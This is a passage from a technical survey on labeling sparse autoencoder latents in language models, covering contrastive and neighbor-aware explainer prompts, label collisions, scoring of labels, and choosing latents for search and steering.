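In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched and compared collections of documents by recording which latents fired on them. They used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B, most of which came with labels. To get more precise labels for some latents, they gave a language model ten documents on which the latent fired, with the active tokens marked, and ten random documents on which it did not. They asked the model to also read the text before the marked tokens, and to name the most specific and concise property that the first ten documents had and the other ten lacked.

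The instruction is sensible, but random documents often lack the examples the explainer needs to follow it. For the latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the prompt shows this only if one of the silent documents uses "stop" in some other way. If 1 percent of documents do, the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 10 percent, so about 90 percent of the time the broad label fits every example in the prompt.

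Jiang and colleagues deal with overlapping labels at a later stage, when they summarize how two sets of documents differ. They take up to 200 latents whose frequencies differ most between the sets, relabel them, and have a language model condense the new labels into at most ten distinct statements. This is enough for a summary, whose readers don't need to tell the latents apart, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a latent.

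### Silent texts that resemble the active ones

Delphi, the library that grew out of the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, can look for more informative silent texts. Its documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, describes a similarity search in version 0.1.3 that embeds the texts and finds silent ones close in meaning to those that activate the latent. ContrastiveExplainer then receives both kinds in one prompt, which should make it less likely to name a property that the silent texts also have. The documentation's example allows up to 15 activating texts and 5 silent ones. Setting `non_activating_source` to "FAISS", the name of the search tool, turns on this explainer automatically.

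The search ignores which other latents fire on the silent texts, so the prompt is not strictly neighbor-aware. Delphi's developers have also mentioned a neighbors option as a source of silent texts, but the documentation does not describe it. Anyone using that option should check whether the texts go to the explainer or only to the judge, because texts that reach only the judge cannot improve the label.

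### What contrast does to labels for image models

The best measurements of contrast in labeling come from image models. MILAN (2022), an early form of the idea, captions the images a neuron responds to most. It favors captions that fit those images but are otherwise uncommon, which penalizes generic descriptions such as "animal". But the penalty depends on how common a caption is in general, not on what other neurons respond to.

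*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting images both to propose labels and to choose among them. For each image that strongly activates a unit (a neuron or an SAE latent), the method finds the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average. Similarity means closeness in the embedding space of CLIP, a model that represents images and text together.

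The test of the first stage used the 200 latents with the highest average activation from an SAE on CLIP. For each latent, a model that reads images and text saw a grid of nine activating images, with or without a second grid of nine contrasting ones, and proposed three labels of at most four words. The 600 proposals included on average 390 different labels without the contrasting images and 529 with them, so the number of repeats fell by about two thirds, from 210 to 71. This is the closest published evidence that contrast reduces exact collisions, although the figures are for proposals and not final labels.

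The contrastive labels were also slightly longer, averaging 13.1 characters compared with 10.7, and longer labels can differ for trivial reasons. But they also predicted the latents' activations better. Bouanani and colleagues used another image-text model to estimate how well each image fits a label, and correlated these estimates with the activations. Contrast improved the correlation significantly for all but one of the models that wrote labels, and by over 18 percent for the model that gained most. One latent responded to photographs of women in various settings, and its contrasting images mostly showed men. Its labels consistently mentioned women when written with contrast, but tended to describe human activity in general without it.

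The second stage chooses a label from a vocabulary, which may include the proposals. Let $\phi(x^+)$ be the CLIP embedding of an activating image and $\phi(x^-)$ the embedding of its contrasting partner, both scaled to length 1. The method removes some of what the two have in common:

$$\mathbf{v}(\gamma) = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-).$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged, while $\gamma = 1$ removes its entire component in the direction of the contrasting image. The method sums the resulting vectors over 30 pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly, and picks the label whose embedding best matches the total.

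Bouanani and colleagues checked each label by generating images from it and measuring how strongly the images activated the unit it described, as a percentage of the unit's maximum activation on real images. They tested 200 units from each of several models. The table gives averages for two of these models, with labels from a fixed vocabulary.

| Way of using the contrasting images | Neurons in ResNet-50 | Latents in a CLIP SAE |
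|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($\gamma = 0$) | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Partial removal ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 31.2% | 57.3% |
| Nearly full removal ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 33.6% | 58.4% |
| Full removal ($\gamma = 1$) | 34.4% | 57.2% |
| Subtract the label's match to the contrasting images | 29.6% | 53.4% |
| Subtract the average contrasting embedding | 28.4% | 52.4% |

Contrast can make a label more accurate, but it can also make it wrong. The images that activated one latent most strongly nearly all showed spiders, and methods without contrast called it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images showed spiders and insects but no webs, and the method correctly changed the label to "spider web". For another latent, methods without contrast correctly chose "elephant". The contrasting images showed other animals from the same habitat, so full removal suppressed the features elephants share with those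 animals, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With partial removal ($\gamma = 0.5$), the method chose "African elephant".

Contrasting images that are too similar caused the same problem on a larger scale. In a test on 64 latents of an SAE for skin images, the activating and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96. For a single pair with that similarity, full removal leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2}$, or 0.28, so it also removes most of the useful information. With the basic vocabulary, the correlation between labels and activations was 12.2 percent at $\gamma = 1$, compared with 18.3 percent for a similar method without contrast. Relabeling SAE latents could run into the same problem, because the neighbors that most need separate labels often have the most similar texts.

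None of these tests used images from a neighboring unit. They show that contrast makes labels more specific and often more accurate, but not that it helps anyone tell two similar units apart.

### Texts from a named neighbor

The tests by McCann and by Delisle and Tan use texts from a neighbor only to score labels, but these texts can also help an explainer write labels. A maintainer who already has such texts for a discrimination test can set some aside for the explainer.

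The following skeleton is a proposal and has not gone through any published test.

```text
A: texts on which the target fires and the neighbor does not
B: texts on which the neighbor fires and the target does not
C: texts on which both fire
(A and C cover strong, middling and weak activations of the
target. Active tokens are marked.)

Write a label of at most 15 words for the target.
- Name what the texts in A and C have in common.
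- Add a condition that separates A from B, if there is one
  that holds for nearly all of A.
- The label must make sense to a reader who has never heard
  of the neighbor.
- If no condition separates A from B, answer NO DIFFERENCE.
```

Including set C keeps the shared concept in the label. Without it, an explainer that looks only for differences might label a latent for plural nouns in algebra as just "algebra", as in the elephant tree example. If the target fires only when the neighbor does, set A is empty and the label has to distinguish C from B. This happens with the "some of" latent, whose neighbor is the broader "of" latent.

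*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of language models that route each token to specialized subnetworks, supports mixing activation strengths. It found that a latent's most strongly activating texts are often very similar, which leads the explainer to describe their literal wording, so it added randomly sampled activating texts to the prompt. It also allowed the explainer to answer "Uninterpretable" instead of guessing. The NO DIFFERENCE answer extends that idea to pairs of latents.

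### A whole colliding group in one prompt

Contrasting a latent with one neighbor at a time can create new collisions. Suppose three latents are all labeled "plural nouns", but one fires in algebra, one in physics and one in news reports. If the explainer contrasts the algebra latent only with the news latent, it may write "plural nouns in scientific text", and it could easily write the same label for the physics latent. Labeling all three together avoids this, because the explainer has to find a condition for each latent that excludes the other two.

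```text
Latents 1 to n currently share the label "[old label]".
Each latent is shown with ten texts on which it fires and the
others do not, and five on which it fires together with another.
```

1. State what all n latents have in common.
2. For each latent, write a label that names the common
   concept and the condition under which this latent fires.
3. Compare every pair of labels. If a reader could not tell
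   two of them apart, revise them.
4. If the texts do not support a difference between two
   latents, give both the same label and list the pair as
   INSEPARABLE.
```

This prompt is also neighbor-aware in the strict sense. For large clusters, the number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle than the length of the prompt. Ten 32-token excerpts for each of the 101 "plural nouns" latents in McCann's corpus total only about 32,000 tokens, but the labels have to distinguish 5,050 pairs. It makes more sense to divide the cluster first by model, layer and component, which a reader can already see, and then into groups of perhaps five to ten latents with similar decoder directions or firing patterns. The new labels still need to be compared across groups afterwards.

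### Training an explainer on activations

SAEExplainer, a language model that He and colleagues trained, writes more specific labels from a latent's decoder direction. They add this direction to the model's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt. The model sees no example texts, whether or not the latent fires on them. They trained it in four steps.

1. They fine-tuned the model on Neuronpedia's default labels for part of a dictionary, to teach it to turn a direction into a label.
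2. The model wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand other latents. A second language model wrote four short texts from each candidate, and the latent's highest activation on any of those texts became the candidate's score.
3. They paired the best candidate with another that scored at least 15 percent lower, where there was one, and trained the model to prefer the best. They chose the strongest of the lower-scoring candidates, so that the model would learn from plausible mistakes.
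4. They repeated the second and third steps with the improved model.

For example, after the first step, the label for one latent in a Llama dictionary was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten texts a language model wrote from it activated the latent strongly. After the last step, the label mentioned shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all ten texts written from it activated the latent strongly.

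SAEExplainer's Feature Semantic Similarity Rate was 3.74 percent, well below the rates for Neuronpedia's default labels and Claude's labels. He et al. describe this as a reduction in semantic collisions, but the rate is a share of pairs of latents with very different decoder directions, so it does not mean that 3.74 percent of latents collide.

SAEExplainer receives no information about neighbors, so the improvement must come from labels that describe each latent more specifically. It's less clear which part of the method made the labels more specific. The similarity rate compares labels with decoder directions, and SAEExplainer writes its labels from those same directions, so the method's first step alone might have lowered the rate. Training on activations improved other scores, but He and colleagues report the similarity rate only for the finished model.

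The training also does not reward the model for writing labels that distinguish neighboring latents. If texts about plural nouns in algebra strongly activate two latents, the label "plural nouns in algebra" will score high for both. Broad labels score low because few texts written from them will activate the latent, but a label is not penalized for fitting two latents equally well.

A small test with people is more relevant to whether labels help tell similar texts apart. Three annotators each read labels for 50 latents and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated each latent. The other text did not activate it at all. On average, they were right 43.67 times out of 50 with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.67 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's defaults. Guessing would give 25. More specific labels clearly helped, but the non-activating texts were not taken from chosen neighboring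 latents, and Claude did nearly as well without special training.

Training SAEExplainer takes roughly ten hours on one large graphics card for a model with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It also uses most of the latents in a small dictionary. For the Gemma dictionaries of 16,384 latents, He and colleagues trained on 15,000 and tested on held-out latents. Someone who used SAEExplainer to label the whole dictionary would mostly be labeling latents it was trained on, including 10,000 whose default labels it was trained to imitate.

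### Whether neighbor-aware prompts reduce collisions

Apparently no one has published a comparison of neighbor-aware and ordinary prompts on the same dictionary, so the size of the effect is unknown. Neighbor-aware prompts will almost certainly reduce exact collisions, since even an arbitrary qualifier makes two labels different. It is still unclear whether the new labels help a judge or a reader tell the latents apart.

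Indirect evidence suggests that neighbors' texts would help explainers write better labels. In Delisle and Tan's tests, labels written without silent texts averaged only about 0.68 on neighbors' texts, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In the image experiments, contrast made labels more varied and better at predicting activations. But He and colleagues found that a stronger explainer can make labels much more specific without contrast, so it may provide some of the benefit that people hope to get from neighbors' texts.

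A fairly simple direct test would start with 1,000 latents that share or nearly share a label with another latent in the same dictionary. The same explainer would label each latent four times: once with no silent texts, once with random ones, once with similar ones and once with texts from the closest neighbor. All four prompts should contain the same activating texts. They should also set the same word limit, because longer labels have more room for detail. A judge from a different model family would compute discrimination and detection scores on fresh texts. Thirty-two pairs per latent would be enough, because the scores would be averaged over so many latents.

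### How contrastive labels go wrong

An explainer that is required to find a difference between two latents may invent one. Suppose the prompt contains ten texts from each of two identical latents, and half of all such texts have some property, such as being in the past tense. The chance that at least eight texts from the first latent and at most two from the second have that property is only about 0.3 percent. But the explainer can choose from many properties, and with 200 independent ones like this, the chance that at least one appears to separate the latents this well is about 45 percent.

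Invented differences do not distinguish the two sides on new texts, so the label's discrimination score falls to around 0.5. They also tend to change when the explainer receives a different sample. A maintainer can estimate how often a prompt produces them by drawing the texts for both sides from a single latent and counting the answers other than NO DIFFERENCE, which is then the only correct answer.

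Contrast can also make a label too narrow. If set A contains only the strongest activations, the explainer may write a label that fits them but excludes much of what activates the latent more weakly. Such a label scores well on texts with strong activations but much worse on those with moderate or weak ones, so it helps to compute the detection score separately for each range.

SAEExplainer's training carries a similar risk, because a label can score highly by naming a single reliable trigger. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate labels from two to ten, texts written from the resulting labels activated the latents more reliably, but the labels became worse at identifying the effects of steering with the latents. They suggest that selecting for high activation narrows a label's meaning. They tested this at only one layer of one model.

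Some contrastive labels make sense only to a reader who knows the neighbor. For example, a reader who finds "the more formal kind of plural noun" in a search result for one latent cannot tell which other kind it refers to. A sign of this problem is that the judge can sort the texts when it has both labels but not when it has only one. Labels that state a plain exception are usually fine. "Numbers other than dates and percentages" describes an absorbed latent well, and readers can understand it without looking up the other latents.

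Finally, a contrastive label is specific to one dictionary. In a retrained or larger dictionary, a qualifier such as "in algebra" can be unnecessary, or several latents can share it. If someone copies old labels to the closest latents in a new dictionary, a lower discrimination score against the new neighbors is the sign of this problem. Storing each label with the name of its dictionary and the neighbors that the explainer compared helps others know when to check it again.

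### Accurate labels that lose on detection

A qualified label may also score badly even when it is right. Parkhamchuk and Payne found evidence of this in a project for SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research. They compared three labels for each of 27 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Delphi wrote the first label. An agent, a language model that could test hypotheses on new texts and steer Gemma-2-2B, wrote the second. Interpretability researchers wrote the third after testing prompts and steering on Neuronpedia, and tried to cover weak activations, edge cases and effects on the output.

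| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Latents with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

For one latent, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 percent on detection. Parkhamchuk and Payne's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the latent, scored 59 percent. They argue that such qualifications lead the judge to make mistakes. They also note that weaker activations, which make up more than 98 percent of the total, are much noisier than the strongest ones, so a label meant to cover them is harder to apply.

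The embedding scores are evidence that the judge is part of the problem. This test matches labels with texts using a small embedding model, with no language model to interpret the labels. The researchers' labels scored almost as high on it as the others. The judge for detection and fuzzing was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model might handle qualified labels better.

Qualifications explain only part of the gap. Some of the researchers' labels describe what a latent does to the output, which does not help a judge predict where it fires. One such label, about anticipating a next token related to applications, scored 55 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for Delphi's label. The researchers also weren't trying to separate latents from their neighbors, and the study covers only 27 latents and gives no margins of error. It therefore shows that careful labels can score lower on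 detection, but not how often neighbor-aware labels would.

An automated relabeler can keep rewording a label instead of investigating the latent further, as the agent did when it made 45 attempts to rephrase one label for a 2 percent improvement in score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because labels like Delphi's scored higher. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

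### A repair loop

Existing systems test and revise labels for one latent at a time. *SAGE* (2025), for example, describes an agent that proposes several explanations of a latent and refines them by testing them on the SAE. A repair loop for collisions can be simpler, because it only has to change colliding labels and can use the discrimination score to check whether a change helped. The steps and thresholds below are a proposal.

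1. List the latents in one dictionary that share a label with another latent or have one that a reader could not tell apart from it. Cross-reference near-duplicates and leave their labels alone.
2. Divide each latent's texts into three sets, one for writing labels, one for choosing among them and one for the final decision. Do the same for the neighbors' texts.
3. Write up to three new labels with one of the neighbor-aware prompts. If the answer is NO DIFFERENCE or INSEPARABLE, stop and add a cross-reference.
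4. Score the candidates on the second set of texts and keep the best one.
5. Score that candidate and the old label on the third set, using the same 100 pairs for discrimination and the same 200 texts for detection.
6. Accept the new label only if its discrimination score is clearly higher and its detection score has not clearly fallen.
7. Compare each accepted label with every other label in the dictionary, and put any new collisions back on the list.

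How large a change counts as "clearly" better or worse depends on how often the judge's answers change with the label. If the old and new labels give different results on 40 of the 100 pairs, a rise in discrimination of less than about 0.13 could be chance. If they give different answers on 40 of the 200 detection texts, a fall in detection of up to about 0.06 could also be chance. Each new label should be compared with the original, because small losses could otherwise add up over several rounds.

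The scores in this example are invented. The latent fires on plural nouns in algebra and currently has the label "plural nouns".

| Label | Discrimination | Detection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 0.52 | 0.71 | Old label |
| plural nouns in formal writing | 0.55 | 0.72 | Reject: does not separate the latents |
| "roots" and "coefficients" in algebra | 0.88 | 0.60 | Reject: too narrow |
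| plural nouns in algebra | 0.86 | 0.81 | Accept |

The third set of texts protects against the kind of score chasing that Parkhamchuk and Payne observed, but only if nobody uses it to choose between candidates. If a label fails on these texts, a second attempt needs to be tested on new texts.

A rule that detection must not fall will sometimes reject a good label because the judge applies it poorly. When discrimination rises but detection falls, the maintainer can shorten the label, move minor details to a separate note and test it again, preferably with a stronger judge. In the breakdown by activation strength, a fall only on weak activations suggests that the label is too narrow, while a fall across the whole range suggests that the wording is hard for the judge to apply.

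A latent's discrimination score depends on its own label and on where the latents fire, not on its neighbor's label, so the order in which the loop changes labels doesn't affect the scores. A maintainer can therefore process many latents at once and compare the new labels at the end of each round.

Testing each of three candidate labels on 64 discrimination texts and 100 detection texts brings the whole procedure to about 1,300 judgments per latent. At the detection prices Paulo and colleagues reported, that costs about 8 cents per latent, or roughly $400 for 5,000 colliding latents. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, which would be $1,950 to $8,500 for the same number. It makes sense to use an agent or a person only for latents whose labels still collide after two or three rounds. If that doesn't produce a better label either, the old one can stay, with a link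 to the neighbor and a few texts on which only one of the two latents fires.

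## Choosing latents by label for search and steering

Many people who use a public dictionary cannot repair its labels first. They can still use the labels to shortlist latents, but they should test the shortlisted latents before choosing one. For search, the test is which latent's activations best separate the texts they want from the texts they don't. For steering, the test is how steering with each latent changes the model's output.

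*Qwen-Scope* (2026) divides existing methods for finding steering latents into two groups. Contrastive methods compare activations on examples with and without a target behavior, while automatic interpretation methods start from labels. Researchers can combine the two by using labels to narrow thousands of latents to a handful, then comparing activations on examples to choose among them.

### What a collision does to label search

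A label search program embeds the user's query and every label with the same model, then ranks the latents by their labels' cosine similarity to the query. Jiang and colleagues start this way, then optionally rerank the list with a language model.

The ranking depends only on the text of the labels. Two latents with the same label have the same embedding, so they tie on every query. The program has to order them by something irrelevant, such as their latent numbers. A reranker given only the labels cannot break the tie either.

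Near collisions produce near ties, which are easier than exact ties to mistake for a meaningful order. Among the four derivatives latents, a search for "calculus" would probably rank latent 3954 first, because only its label contains that word. A search for "derivative notation" would probably rank latent 7537 first, because its label refers to notations. In both cases the order depends on the explainer's wording, so it is a poor guide to which latent fires most reliably on the texts the user has in mind. A quick check is to phrase the query in three or four ways and treat the top latents as tied if they keep changing places.

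If a cluster is large, the first page of search results can also omit the wanted latent. If a search covered all 101 "plural nouns" latents in McCann's corpus and showed ten of them in arbitrary order, a particular one would appear only about 10 percent of the time. Limiting the search to one model, layer and component makes an omission less likely.

Finally, a label search cannot find a latent that has no label. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in their dictionary, leaving 6 percent unlabeled.

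### Choosing by activation

The following procedure uses the labels only to find candidates.

1. Limit the search to the dictionary that the project will use.
2. Retrieve the whole group. Extend the list past the last near tie, and add latents that the label set cross-references or whose decoder directions are close to those of the top results.
3. Collect about ten texts that have the wanted property and ten similar texts that lack it.
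4. Run all the texts through the model and the SAE, and record each candidate's highest activation on each text.
5. Compute each candidate's AUROC on these texts, using its activations in place of a judge's scores. Choose the highest and check it on fresh texts.

The unwanted texts should be hard negatives. For a search about derivatives in calculus, they might discuss integrals or financial derivatives.

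Twenty texts are enough to test a shortlist of latents but too few to search a whole dictionary. A latent that ordered ten wanted and ten unwanted texts at random would have about a 0.08 percent chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.9. With five such latents, the chance that at least one would reach it is about 0.4 percent. But if all 16,384 latents in a small dictionary ordered the texts at random, about twelve would reach 0.9. The real number would be lower, since many latents don't activate on any of the twenty texts.

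*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering toward them, provides good evidence that choosing latents by testing them on labeled texts works better than choosing them by their labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four Gemma Scope dictionaries, two for Gemma-2-2B and two for Gemma-2-9B, and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that express each concept. One method used the latent whose label had supplied the concept. Another searched the dictionary for the latent with the highest AUROC on 144 training texts, half of which expressed the concept.

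They tested both methods on separate texts, including hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense. Latents chosen by label averaged an AUROC of 0.695, and those chosen with the training texts averaged 0.917. The improvement was large in all four dictionaries. For many concepts, then, another latent detected the concept better than the one chosen by label.

Collisions could produce this result, because when several latents respond to a concept, the one that supplied the label may not cover it best. A wrong label would also produce this result, and the benchmark's main results do not separate the two causes. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to automated labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. One could look for collisions by checking whether the latent chosen with training texts has nearly the same label as the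 one it replaced.

The test may also have been easier than a search of natural text, because texts that a language model writes to express a concept probably contain telltale words. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost the same as the better-chosen latents.

### Searching with several latents at once

Jiang and colleagues tested label search for finding texts. They selected latents by label, then scored each text by a weighted sum of those latents' activations. They used six datasets of 10,000 texts each: chat prompts, chat responses, reasoning traces, web and reference documents, biology abstracts and short stories. For each dataset they wrote 30 to 50 queries about properties such as tone or reasoning style, and a language model judged which texts had each property.

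The SAE search generally matched or beat searches based on text embeddings or keywords, and it did best on chat data and other texts related to language models. Results were slightly worse without the reranking step. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an embedding search returned a text about loops, while the SAE search returned a text that repeated itself. This was an easy case for label search because one latent's label, "model is stuck in repetitive output loop", matched the query almost word for word.

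Jiang and colleagues did not measure collisions, but their method makes some collisions less harmful. If a concept is split among several latents with the same label, a weighted sum can include all of them and so cover more of the relevant texts. But if one of those latents fires on something else, and its weight depends only on its label, it counts as much as the accurate ones.

They also relabeled every latent, using texts from two large collections, and repeated the test. Retrieval improved on the datasets that resembled those collections. This is direct evidence that labels affect search results, but the new labels may have helped because they were more accurate, whether or not fewer of them collided.

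For some tasks, the user wants a whole set of latents with similar labels. To group 1,000 solutions to math problems by style of reasoning, Jiang and colleagues kept the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning", so they didn't have to decide which one was right.

### Steering with each candidate

In symbols, steering with latent $i$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the model's activation $\mathbf{h}$ to

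$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Latents with the same label usually have different directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, so each candidate needs its own test.

A fair comparison needs more than the same $\alpha$ for every candidate, because the model may be much more sensitive to one direction than to another. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, match latents by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities. If $P$ gives the probabilities with steering and $Q$ those without it, the usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

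$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

A comparison of candidates could then go as follows.

1. Choose several neutral prompts, such as "I think", and several from the intended use.
2. For each candidate, find the values of $\alpha$ that give the same three or four levels of divergence, averaged over the prompts.
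3. Generate about 50 continuations at each level. Do the same with a randomly chosen latent, and generate some continuations without steering.
4. Have a judge rate the wanted effect and the fluency of each text without knowing which latent produced it.
5. Choose the candidate with the strongest effect at an acceptable level of fluency, and confirm the choice on fresh prompts.

Using several divergence levels matters because a latent that has little effect at a low level may still produce fluent text at a higher one, where another candidate's text has become repetitive. The fresh prompts guard against choosing a strength that happened to suit the first set. Wu and colleagues likewise chose the steering strength on half of their instructions and scored it on the other half.

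### Evidence on which latents steer well

In AxBench, a judge rates each steered response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The table gives averages over the four dictionaries. The difference of means is the average activation vector on the training texts that express the concept, minus the average on those that do not.

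| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Using training texts to choose a latent greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A user who finds several latents with matching labels therefore cannot assume that the one that best detects a concept will also work best for steering toward it.

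*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation, distinguishing input latents, which track what the model is reading, from output latents, which change what it writes. One latent at layer 8 of a Gemma model fires on "primary" and also has "primary" among its most promoted tokens. Steering strongly with it made the model mostly repeat "school", as though continuing from the word "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

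To find output latents cheaply, Arad and colleagues calculate an output score. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, then amplify the latent on the prompt "In my experience,". Let $r$ be the rank of the most likely of these tokens among the model's predictions, $p$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the change in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

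when they amplify the latent. It is high if steering makes the latent's own promoted tokens likely.

One study tested 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, counting how often the tokens each latent promotes appeared in 20-token continuations. They appeared 0.5 to 0.6 times on average across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Most latents with high output scores were in the last third of the layers, so when the same label occurs at several layers, it is often better to try a later latent first.

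Arad and colleagues also applied the output score to AxBench's latents for Gemma-2-9B. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86 percent) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21 percent). They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that compares the filtered latents with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which are much lower than those from their own unfiltered runs.

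The filter also drops every concept whose latent has a low output score. The average then covers fewer concepts, probably ones that suit SAEs better, so it is not directly comparable with the scores of methods tested on all the concepts.

This experiment did not measure collisions either. It removed weak latents without looking for better ones with the same label. Someone with a shortlist of latents that share a label could compare their output scores, since this takes only one run of the model per candidate, but they would also have to read the promoted tokens. A high output score for derivatives latent 3510 would mean only that steering with it makes tokens like "InitVars" and "endphp" more likely. Latent 7537, which promotes "slope" and "gradients", is more promising for steering toward calculus, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

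Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by choosing the latents and the labels together. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and used their human-assigned tags, such as "baseball", as possible labels. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fires predicts the tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents gave results close to those AxBench reports for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small number of added weights. Prompting still did better.

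Jørgensen and Hansen also compared the selected latents with random ones, using Neuronpedia's original labels for both. The selected latents steered better even without the output score filter. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where labeled texts did not help, probably because Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag without a good latent, while Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept. The newer result shows that some latents steer well toward simple labels, but not that labeled texts can find the best latent among several with the same label. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure can give several latents the same tag, so it could be used to compare them, but they did not measure collisions.

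### Labels for effects

People can also search descriptions of what each latent does to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that fires on sentences about business and competition but promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based only on the activating texts would not help someone looking for a latent to steer toward war.

They produced labels in three ways. The first was the usual summary of activating texts. For the second, they showed the explainer the tokens that the decoder direction promotes and suppresses most, which take only one matrix multiplication to find. For the third, they amplified the latent on 32 random prompts and used the tokens whose scores changed most.

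In one test of whether a label matches a latent's effects, a judge saw three sets of steered texts, one from steering with the latent itself and two from steering with random latents. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Labels based on output tokens generally did better on this test, while labels based on activating texts did better at predicting inputs. The differences were as large as 15 to 30 percent. Combining all three sources did best on both tests in most cases.

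He and colleagues later used the same kind of test to compare several sets of labels. Across six layers in three models, the judge matched SAEExplainer's labels to steered texts 4 to 15 percentage points more often than Neuronpedia's default labels. Users can thus learn more about steering from better labels, even when the latents stay the same.

Neither study measured collisions, and the judge's task in the first study was too easy to reveal them. Given a label as broad as "mathematics", the judge could pick out the texts from a derivatives latent if the other two sets came from random latents. Replacing the random latents with two that share the label would test whether the label identifies its latent's effect.

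Maintainers could store two labels for each latent, one for its inputs and one for its effects, and let users choose which to search. For the derivatives latents, the effects label would probably distinguish latent 7537 from the others. Where the promoted tokens have no readable theme, the maintainer should leave the effects label blank so that the explainer doesn't invent a theme.

### One latent, several or none

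A single latent is the best choice when one candidate clearly performs better than the others on fresh texts or prompts. Using one latent also keeps the result easy to report and repeat.

Using several latents makes sense when each covers part of the concept. For detection, a user can take the highest activation in the group, after scaling each latent so that one with large activations does not dominate. Removing a concept may also require the whole group, since any latents left active can still represent the concept.

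Steering with several latents at once is riskier. The decoder directions of the article and possessive latents have a cosine similarity of 0.74. If both directions have length 1, adding both with the same $\alpha$ gives a vector of length $\alpha\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.74}$, or about $1.87\alpha$. This is mostly a stronger push in the direction they share. A fair comparison with a single latent therefore requires scaling down the combined vector until it changes the model's predictions as much as the single latent does.

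Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether including neighbors improves steering. They modified four existing methods that score latents on contrasting examples and steer with the top-scoring ones. Their version uses fewer top-scoring latents and fills the remaining places with latents that have similar decoder directions and fairly good scores. It gives these neighbors less weight the further their directions are from those of the top-scoring latents.

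Across three tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, success improved in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points (1.4 on average), and fluency hardly changed. Simply using ten times as many latents lowered success in the one task where this was tested. Neighbors can help, but the gains are usually small and depend on which neighbors are chosen.

Liu and colleagues chose latents by examples and geometry, and they list labels for some of the neighbors, though they did not measure collisions. A latent labeled "expressions of strong frustration or anger" has a neighbor labeled "profanity and strong negative emotions", but their decoder cosine is only 0.20. Another latent, labeled as medical test results, has a decoder cosine of 0.44 with a neighbor labeled as punctuation marks. A similar label or a similar direction alone is not enough to decide which latents belong together for steering.

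Sometimes it is best not to use a latent. If no candidate separates the texts, or none has more effect than a random latent at the same divergence, another search with different wording may help, but steering with the top result probably won't. Simpler methods may work better than even a good latent. In AxBench, a difference of means, which can be computed from collected wanted and unwanted texts, did better than either way of choosing latents. For steering, a prompt did better still. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful for research than for products.

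### Naming latents in circuit diagrams

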